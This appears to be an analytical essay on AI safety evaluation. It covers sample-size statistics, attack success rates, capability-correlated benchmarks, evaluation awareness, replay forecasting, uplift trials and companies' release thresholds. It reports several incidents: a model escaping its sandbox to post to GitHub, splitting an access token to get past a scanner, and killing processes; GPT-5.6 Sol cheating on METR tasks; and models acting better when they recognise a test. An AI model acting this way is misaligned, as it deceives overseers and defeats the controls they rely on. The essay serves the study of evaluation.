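| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
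| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Most of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined are big enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100, but all are far too small to rule out 1 in 10,000. The largest has 2,100 prompts. The number of prompts needed also depends on how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who starts out undecided and thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay would need 915 prompts without a failure if the worrying rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. Kaur treats 100,000 prompts as a practical maximum. If the worrying rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, that many prompts without a failure can't halve the odds that the model is unsafe.

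The core of this argument is sound, and its mathematics, as Kaur acknowledges, is decades old. Kaur also calculates that at a 1% failure rate, a clean run on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because both results count in the model's favour. A model with a 1% failure rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts, and one with half that rate two or three times, so a single failure is fewer than either rate predicts. Kaur mentions this, but it means the calculation doesn't show that a clean record can outweigh evidence against the model. Kaur also agrees that one reproduced failure is enough to prove that a model can produce a dangerous answer.

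Kaur counts a whole campaign of attacks as one trial, because an attacker who learns from each attempt isn't running independent trials. The 695,000 attempts that attackers made on one version of Anthropic's filters therefore don't show that the maximum of 100,000 is too low.

One red-team campaign can still provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. If a red team breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, its failure to break a system cuts the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about a 0.1% failure rate. A team that breaks 90% of unsafe systems but also 85% of safe ones provides very little evidence when it fails, even though its success rate on unsafe systems is the same.

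These percentages are invented for illustration. To estimate real ones, a developer would have to test the team on one model known to be vulnerable and another known to be acceptable. Kaur finds that laboratories often build suitable vulnerable models but almost never report how often their testers break them. Without that figure, a red team's failure to find anything could mean that the system is strong or that the team is weak. By contrast, UK AISI's experts jailbroke every system covered by its trends report. Their success alone therefore no longer distinguishes strong systems from weak ones, though the number of hours they need can still do so.

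### Why attack success rates often can't be compared

Developers and researchers usually summarize red-teaming results as an attack success rate. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a position paper from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft Research show how two such rates can measure different things. Their main example is a study that reported 89% success for a new jailbreak method on a Llama 2 model and 31% for an older one. The new method got 392 answers to each question and was judged by the most harmful one, while the older method got only one answer per question. With 392 tries per question, an attack that works on 1% of tries would succeed at least once on 98% of questions.

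The team then tried a crude attack, asking a smaller Llama 2 model each harmful question 50 times with the randomness turned up. For 83% of the questions, at least one answer counted as harmful. In another study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on that model. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point difference means little, but much of the apparent power of a sophisticated jailbreak may come from repetition.

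These studies also label some harmless questions as harmful. One set of 160 questions included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the set's ten questions on political activities. A model that gives useful answers to the other nine still gets a bad safety score.

A judge's errors can even make two equally safe models appear to differ. Suppose half of all attacks succeed against each model, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers. With the first model, it catches 76% of the successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of the failed ones, giving a measured success rate of 46%. With the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, giving 60%. The measured rates differ because the judge misses more successful attacks on the first model and wrongly flags more failed ones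 on the second. This can happen in practice. Researchers found that their judges often mistook Claude 2.1's unusual way of responding safely for compliance.

Wan and colleagues measured how much the choice of judge affects red-teaming results. They reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. They then applied eight judges from these papers to the same 1,040 answers from attacks on Llama 2 and Llama 3. The attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model. Attacks succeeded more often against Llama 2 according to the HarmBench classifier (4.4% against 1.9%), but more often against Llama 3 according to OpenAI's moderation filter (7.7% against 3.5%). Human labels showed hardly any difference between the two models.

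Some of this disagreement was about what counts as harm. When Llama 3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear, two judges flagged it for violence and two others treated it as parody. Some of the disagreement came from plain errors, such as when OpenAI's filter flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. One person provided all the human labels, and the models are old and small, so the exact percentages matter less than the reversal.

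### Safety benchmarks that measure something else

A benchmark can be large and have a reliable judge but still measure the wrong thing. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gave dozens of models a general ability score based on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, then compared that ranking with the models' rankings on safety benchmarks. For around half of the safety benchmarks, the rankings were very similar. The correlation was 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests everyday moral judgement (1 would mean identical rankings). A company could therefore train a bigger model and advertise its higher "safety" scores as safety progress, which is the practice the title refers to.

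This was not true of every benchmark. As ability rose, resistance to jailbreaks fell slightly. Sycophancy got worse (a correlation of −0.67), and so did scores on a test that penalises knowledge useful for biological weapons (−0.88). *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose to use dangerous abilities, found almost no relation between general ability and safety, with a correlation of about 0.10. Even where the correlation is high, an improvement can still be useful, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better for its users, whatever the cause. The correlation only undermines the claim that safety work caused the improvement.

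In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found similar problems in newer tests for AI agents. They ran 18 models from 2024 and 2025 through three of these tests and got three different rankings. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, came first on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks, but second to last at resisting prompt injection. AgentHarm's score depends on how much of the harmful task the agent completes, so a model that tries and fails can score as well as one that refuses. In the third test, R-Judge, a model judges whether recorded actions were unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

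*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 81% covered only risks already known to researchers. About 68% used single exchanges, although real conversations are often longer. 79% measured safety only by the share of answers that passed or failed, so a rude joke counted as much as usable instructions for making a weapon.

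A failure rate also doesn't measure how many people encounter the failure, so two models with the same rate can pose different risks. Yu and colleagues tested chatbots on simulated conversations with American teenagers about suicide attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time, but the estimated potential harm was about 14 times as high for Sol, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The estimate depends on rough assumptions about usage.

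### When testers don't get a model's best

A low score on a capability test may mean that the model can't do the task, or that the testers didn't try hard enough to make it succeed. Testers can give it more time, more attempts, better tools, or a better scaffold, which is the software that lets a model work through a task step by step. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) used one simple scaffold with larger computing budgets, and treats its results as a conservative lower bound on what extra computing can achieve. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's ability is really a claim about a test configuration unless it describes how testers elicited that ability. The question format can also matter. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) predicts, from experiments on other safety properties, that multiple-choice tests will misjudge the risk from models'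 knowledge of weapons and hacking.

Tests that don't draw out a model's full abilities usually make it look less dangerous than it is. A high score on a dangerous task can therefore be convincing even when the test is crude, but how much a low score proves depends on how hard the testers tried to get a high one. Short testing periods limit how much they can try.

Cheating can reverse this, because it inflates the score. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, encountered this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that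 revealed the expected answer.

| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for finding loopholes, which is a real ability but not the one METR wanted to measure. Leaving such attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR does not consider any of the three resulting estimates a robust measurement.

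METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI progress and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but the test meant to provide independent evidence contributed little to it.

### When a rough test is good enough

Even an imperfect test often catches gross failures and puts risks in a sensible order. A model that fails once in 100 tries has only a 0.5% chance of passing 520 independent prompts. If the prompts come in families of 25, as in the earlier example, that chance rises to about 21%, so the test would still catch most such models.

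Large differences can also be detected when measurement is poor. Wan and colleagues compared two attacks, one that adds a string of odd characters to the prompt and one that disables the model's refusals by changing its internals. The second was more effective by 58 to 91 percentage points, depending on which of the eight judges scored the results. Someone choosing which attack to defend against first would not need a more precise figure. FAR.AI's result of 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok and none for Claude is similarly hard to attribute to a faulty judge.

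Small differences between models are harder to detect. If one model fails 1% of the time and another 0.5%, a comparison on 520 prompts has only a 23% chance of detecting the difference, according to Kaur. An 80% chance would require about 3,700 prompts for each model. Many published rankings of leading models depend on differences too small for their tests to detect reliably.

A rough measurement may also be enough for some decisions. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, had a time horizon between 75 and 350 minutes. METR still judged the model to be a low-risk step from its predecessors, because it only needed to know whether the model was far ahead of the trend. The same uncertainty would be a serious problem for a model close to a danger threshold, and Sol's interval of 13 to 11,400 hours would be useless for almost any decision.

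The reply is weakest for rare catastrophes, because a test that never triggers the failure can't detect it or show which models are more prone to it. Kaur suggests using other evidence, such as trials of how much a model helps people with a harmful task and studies of the model's internal workings. Researchers have not yet calculated how much a reassuring result from either would prove.

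## Do models behave in use as they behaved in tests?

Models often behave differently in use than in tests. A model may behave better in a test because it recognises the test, or worse because the test is stranger than ordinary work. Real use also includes situations that no tester thought of. Even a model that behaves the same in both settings may do more or less harm than one would expect from its test results, because the harm depends partly on who uses the model and what else they need to succeed.

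Evaluators have mixed views on how well tests predict a model's behaviour in use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to learn much from a test about any setting other than the one tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, thinks the problem grows as testers move from a single model to a full system and then to several systems working together, since each step adds sources of variation. Conrad Stosz told NPR that evaluation results are among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models. Both views can be right, because tests may predict behaviour poorly and still be better than the other evidence available. For some kinds of behaviour, researchers have now measured how weak the prediction is.

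### Measuring whether a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. The simplest way to measure it is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions. The models' AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

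These scores depend on which transcripts are used. All the models rated real sessions written by Claude as more natural than those written by GPT or Gemini models, and this effect was large enough to change the ranking of models. Li and colleagues correct for it, but earlier measurements did not.

Standard safety tests are particularly easy for models to recognise. When OpenAI researchers had GPT-5.2 classify its own transcripts, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of those from each kind of traditional test, compared with 5.4% of those from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called "solution.py".

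A model that can recognize a test when asked may never consider the possibility while taking one. Researchers therefore also search its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for remarks such as "this could be a test". In early 2025, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research saw such remarks in 1% or 2% of cases with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Later that year, Apollo and OpenAI compared two checkpoints from an experimental OpenAI training run that used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the successful attempts. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that the rate rose from 2% at the early checkpoint to 20.6% at the late one. The late checkpoint also regularly searched its own files for the script that would grade it.

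Nobody has found a reliable way to stop the rise in models saying that they are being tested. For one stage of their anti-scheming training, Apollo and OpenAI removed the examples in which the model mentioned being tested, but the mentions still increased. Anthropic used different training procedures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, yet the two models mentioned being tested at similar rates. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier models to say that it was being tested.

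These remarks give only a lower limit on how often models recognise tests, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports evidence that the model could often tell tests from real use without saying so. It also reports fewer remarks than for Opus 4.5, which on its own would have looked like an improvement.

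Researchers examine a model's internal signals to detect whether it recognizes a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal signals of six models, and it could distinguish test prompts from real ones in all six, with an AUROC above 0.7. This doesn't establish that the models recognized the tests, because the classifier might respond to the format of the prompts rather than to anything like a belief about being tested.

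Anthropic also checks whether recognizing a test affects what a model does. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal signals examines each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that recognizing the test shaped a real choice. For Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts reached that level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) makes the fair objection that Anthropic does not report in which direction those choices changed, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell whether to adjust the safety results down, up or not at all.

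### What recognition does to behaviour

Researchers can check whether noticing a test affects a model's behaviour by changing the model's awareness of it. When Apollo and OpenAI deleted a model's remarks about being tested from its reasoning and let it continue, covert misbehaviour became more common. It became less common when they inserted such remarks into reasoning that had none. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) recounts a similar experiment in which Anthropic weakened signals inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were linked to awareness of tests. In some cases, the model then became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. Some of those signals represented fake or suspicious content in general, so weakening them may have changed more than awareness.

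Both experiments suggest that models behave better when they notice a test, as most people fear. However, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues added and removed the same sort of remarks in open-weight models and found at most small effects on the answers. Perhaps noticing a test affects those models less. Or perhaps they still silently recognize the test after the remark is deleted, which Hobbhahn thinks may be why the effect in his own experiment was only partial.

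The effect of telling a model that it is being tested also differs between successive versions of one model. The researcher who posts as peralice gave two Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a line in the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while Fable 5.1 took it in 57% and 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but the size of Fable 5.2's drop casts doubt on using such tasks to certify it. Fable 5.2 still cheated on a separate programming task with exploitable flaws, one that hadn't been designed as a trap.

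At OpenAI, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models heed warnings, then compared the results with the same models' behaviour in similar real sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned a test in 57% to 84% of the test runs and in 5% to 24% of the real sessions, so in this case they behaved worse where they more often recognised a test.

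Hsu and Arnesen think the model's belief about the purpose of the test matters most. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about heeding warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% when it guessed that the testers wanted it to resist prompt injection. This is plausible because a warning found in a file can look like an instruction planted by an attacker, and a model that suspects a trap will ignore it. The sample is small and the match between tests and real sessions is rough, but the explanation would also account for much of the disagreement among the other experiments. A model that tries to give testers what they want will look safer than it is when it guesses their purpose correctly, and may look worse when it guesses wrong.

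A bad test result can also fail to predict how a model behaves in use. Li and colleagues point out that a model may act recklessly because it has detected that the action is simulated and has no consequences. A developer who treats every failure as real could then spend months training away behaviour that no customer would have seen.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), citing an Anthropic document, reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue a verdict on a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, warned in an open statement that developers are losing the ability to test how models behave when they believe nobody is watching. Mallen, who is more optimistic, told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current AIs don't game their tasks to pursue some goal far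 beyond the task. If he is right, a model that behaves well because it expects a grade makes testing harder, but it isn't waiting for a chance to pursue such a goal.

Testers have two main remedies for a model's awareness of being tested. They can suppress the internal signals of that awareness during the test. This worked on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to behave differently when tested, but it requires access to the model's internals. Testers can also make the test more realistic, which is difficult. Hobbhahn describes models that are wrong about the current date or reject the name of their own successor. These models treat an accurate scenario as fake, so testers have to adapt the scenario to the model's mistakes. He also worries that any remedy may only make the awareness less visible.

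### Forecasting behaviour from real conversations

A more radical solution is to replay real scenarios instead of writing test ones, as OpenAI did when it gave Astra its employees' old coding tasks. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with anonymised ChatGPT conversations, having the new model write the next reply to a user's message. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about using a tool. The researchers used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release, then ran the same checks on its real traffic and compared the two. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5, released between August 2025 and March 2026.

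Replaying conversations largely solves the problem of models recognizing tests of ordinary chat. Models showed signs of evaluation awareness in replayed conversations at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic. By contrast, in traditional alignment tests, GPT-5.2 reasoned about how someone might grade or monitor it in 62% to 76% of runs, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

Replay was good at predicting the direction of change. Where the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, replay correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time in the categories that OpenAI's usual tests for banned content cover, and 84% of the time when the researchers included other categories. The usual tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble in the past, were right 54% of the time, hardly better than chance. OpenAI publishes these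 tests in its system cards. They may still be useful for finding weaknesses, but they gave customers almost no indication of whether the next model would misbehave more often.

Replay was less successful at predicting exact rates. Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but much of that probably comes from distinguishing common misbehaviours from rare ones, and the same ones tend to be common or rare from one model to the next. The table shows how often replay came closer to the real rate for GPT-5.4 than two alternatives did: an estimate from the usual tests, and an assumption that nothing would change.

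| Replay came closer than | All categories | Rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | Rate changed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| An estimate from the usual tests | 6 of 9 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 |
| Assuming no change from the previous model | 11 of 20 | 8 of 11 | 3 of 9 |

Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that replay would forecast better than assuming no change, but overall it didn't. They fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although they had improved the method after the model's release. Replay seems most useful when a new model differs a lot from the old one, which is also when developers most need a forecast.

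The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had looked something up. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the replay software and the real product. They calculate that with a perfect replica, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Calculator hacking is also the method's best success, because it first appeared with GPT-5.1 and an audit of replayed conversations would have revealed it before release. But the researchers ran that audit after the release, and it is a single example of a fairly common misbehaviour.

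Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because actions such as deleting a file or querying a database need a response, and running an untested model on live systems would defeat the purpose of testing it first. OpenAI therefore has another model simulate the tools. At first, when GPT-5.4 was given a real session and a simulated one and had to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. This raised the figure to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, though a later model may detect more differences. Infobae reports that in December 2026 OpenAI warned that inconsistencies in simulated tool responses can reveal to a model that it is being tested, even when the conversation itself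 is real.

Replaying old conversations, like any other test, will usually miss a failure that is too rare for the sample, such as one that happens once in 10 million conversations when the sample is one million. Old conversations also lack the requests that people will start making only after a more capable model exists.

### The long-running model that OpenAI paused

OpenAI ran into that last problem in 2026 with a model it built to work alone on hard problems for very long periods. OpenAI gave some of its staff monitored access to the model, which had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The model had been through the company's existing tests, but it soon did things those tests had not captured. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes two of the incidents.

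In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's rules asked for submissions on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the contest's rules. It spent an hour looking for a flaw in the sandbox, the isolated environment meant to keep it off the internet, then found one and published its work. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and went on to use it. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

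In the other case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem from the server that ran the evaluation. A security scanner detected an access token, a kind of password, and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token into two pieces, disguised them and had the program put them back together as it ran. It wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

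The tests missed this because they were too short, not because of evaluation awareness. In a ten-minute test, a model that stops at the first obstacle looks the same as one that would find a way round it after an hour. Many safeguards also check one action at a time, and here each action could look acceptable even though the whole sequence did not.

OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions, because its models tended to lose track of them, and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. That rating is too lenient in at least one case, in which the model issued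 a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine. The command did no damage only because it timed out. OpenAI later restored limited access, and by July 20 it had seen no serious circumvention in several weeks.

The episode is good evidence that a fixed set of tests can miss serious behaviour in a new kind of model, since a company has little reason to invent such a story about itself. The evidence that the repair worked is weaker. OpenAI reports that progress on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use, but it gives no figures, and it introduced the monitor and the extra training at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. It seems clear that limited internal use worked as a test, and a better one than those before it, although the method on GitHub shows that this use was not contained.

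One weakness of tests built from incidents is that developers know exactly what to fix. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. But Astra overstepped more often than Sol in UK AISI's supply-chain exercise. OpenAI revised Astra's system card to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should take evaluation awareness into account. A perfect score on a test built from one incident is best read as evidence that the same incident is less likely to happen again.

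### What people can do with a model's help

Tests of a model's dangerous knowledge don't measure whether a person could put that knowledge to use. Models now do better than experts on written tests of laboratory planning and troubleshooting, which might suggest that they could turn a beginner into a competent virologist. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the most direct check on this, a randomised trial that the research group Active Site ran in a Massachusetts laboratory in the summer of 2025.

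The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours, they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with their filters for dangerous content switched off. Nobody gave the participants protocols or told them which materials to use. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

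The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without. They underestimated how hard the work was and wrongly expected AI to more than double the success rate.

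The AI group did better on most of the smaller outcomes. In the cell task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner on average. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across the four tasks after basic pipetting. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success in a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

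One interpretation of the trial is that written benchmarks exaggerate the danger. Experts write the questions in technical language and can tell when an answer is wrong. The novices couldn't, and in the DNA task the models often gave them incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Much of the skill the tasks required was also physical. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, probably because keeping cells sterile is easier to learn from a video than from a description. In the cell task, participants who used the models more did no better than those who used them less.

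On the other reading, the trial was too small and too early to be reassuring. With so few successes, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, an obvious step when asking why cells are dying. More practised users might have got more out of the same models. The models are also now old. The newest were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which participants received only in the last weeks of the trial. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

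The two readings concern different questions, so they conflict less than they seem to. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes measuring uplift as the performance of people with AI divided by that of people with ordinary tools. It gives a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that a safety study should be able to detect. On the trial's main outcome, the ratio was 0.79, and the upper end of its interval was 2.62. The trial is therefore evidence against a fivefold uplift for untrained novices using the models of mid-2025, which no benchmark could provide. It can't rule out a doubling, which would matter if many people tried. It also can't show what a trained biologist could do with AI, or whether a novice could obtain the materials and set up a laboratory, since the researchers supplied both.

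For current models, the trial mainly shows that high benchmark scores don't necessarily mean much help for novices. GPT-6 Astra outscores OpenAI's expert baseline on questions about failed virus experiments, but earlier models also outscored experts on similar tests and gave novices modest help at most. Whether Astra would help them more is unknown. A trial like this takes months to plan, run and analyse, and developers release several new models in that time. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests using past trials to work out how benchmark scores translate into uplift, then forecasting each new model's uplift from its scores and saving human trials for spot checks. That would require many more trials than anyone has run. Earlier hands-on studies were short or had ten participants or fewer, so there is hardly any data on how scores relate to uplift.

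## Do test results change what companies release?

Test results do change releases, but companies usually respond by adding safeguards and launching anyway. The clearest exception so far is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved in September 2026 after it did badly in alignment tests. But in April 2025 OpenAI shipped a ChatGPT update despite doubts from some of its own testers, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models.

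### How a release threshold works

A release threshold combines a written description of a dangerous ability, tests for that ability, and a response the company promises in advance. Companies set thresholds early because it is much harder to judge honestly whether a model is safe to release once the product is finished and has a launch date. Several developers have such policies, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what they share, including conditions for halting development and an intention to test models at their full ability.

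OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of capability. A High model could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and a Critical model could open up new ones. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI tests for these abilities with automated benchmarks and trials run by experts.

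Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model rated High until its safeguards "sufficiently" minimize the risk of severe harm. A model rated Critical needs such safeguards even during development. The company's Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, further testing or stronger protections, but OpenAI's leaders decide. The framework therefore lets OpenAI release a dangerous model if the company itself judges the safeguards sufficient, and it sets no numerical limit on the remaining risk.

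Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to go further. It set out protections for each level of dangerous ability. For example, a model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make and use a biological weapon needed stronger filters and better security against theft. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the protections in place before its models reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. In principle, a test result could therefore stop the company from building its next model.

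### Dangerous abilities bring stronger safeguards

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it treated the system as having High capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but chose to take precautions anyway. These were refusal training, always-on monitors, and a process for acting against abusive accounts. Treating an unclear result as a positive one is sensible because a low score on a capability test proves little.

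Outsiders could check part of this decision, since UK AISI was red teaming OpenAI's biological safeguards around that time. It was harder to check whether the agent needed those safeguards, because OpenAI hadn't established that itself.

GPT-6 Astra went through a similar process, but with stronger evidence of danger. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in the model. Astra then scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The solutions might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously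 unknown flaws. In a separate trial with experts, it combined several flaws in a well-defended operating system to give an ordinary user account full control of the machine.

OpenAI responded with restrictions inside and outside the company. The internal ones had already begun with the training pause after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to stop the activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers, a substantial increase for a company short of time and chips.

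For customers, the main restriction was on advanced hacking work, which OpenAI opened to a small group of testers and planned to extend to defenders through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. Accounts that OpenAI considers risky get a model that refuses more. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that false alarms from the safeguards could also interrupt unrelated or long-running tasks. ChatGPT users may be able to review the flagged action, but if the software is connected directly to the model, the task stops.

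OpenAI released Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after the first warning. The tests had delayed the launch and led OpenAI to restrict one group of features, but it otherwise made the model available to everyone. Outsiders could check some of the evidence. V8's developers can confirm whether the two newly discovered flaws are real, and UK AISI and Apollo Research both tested Astra's behaviour before release. But only OpenAI judged that the safeguards were good enough.

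In November 2026 the company applied the same approach to a model built specifically to find and exploit software flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a few vetted customers and planned to extend access within weeks to everyone approved for its most permissive security programme. The evidence of danger is strong in this case, because OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, classified as high severity. On the same day, OpenAI opened the previous cyber model to all customers in that programme. Such restrictions depend partly on timing and loosen as newer models arrive.

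### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

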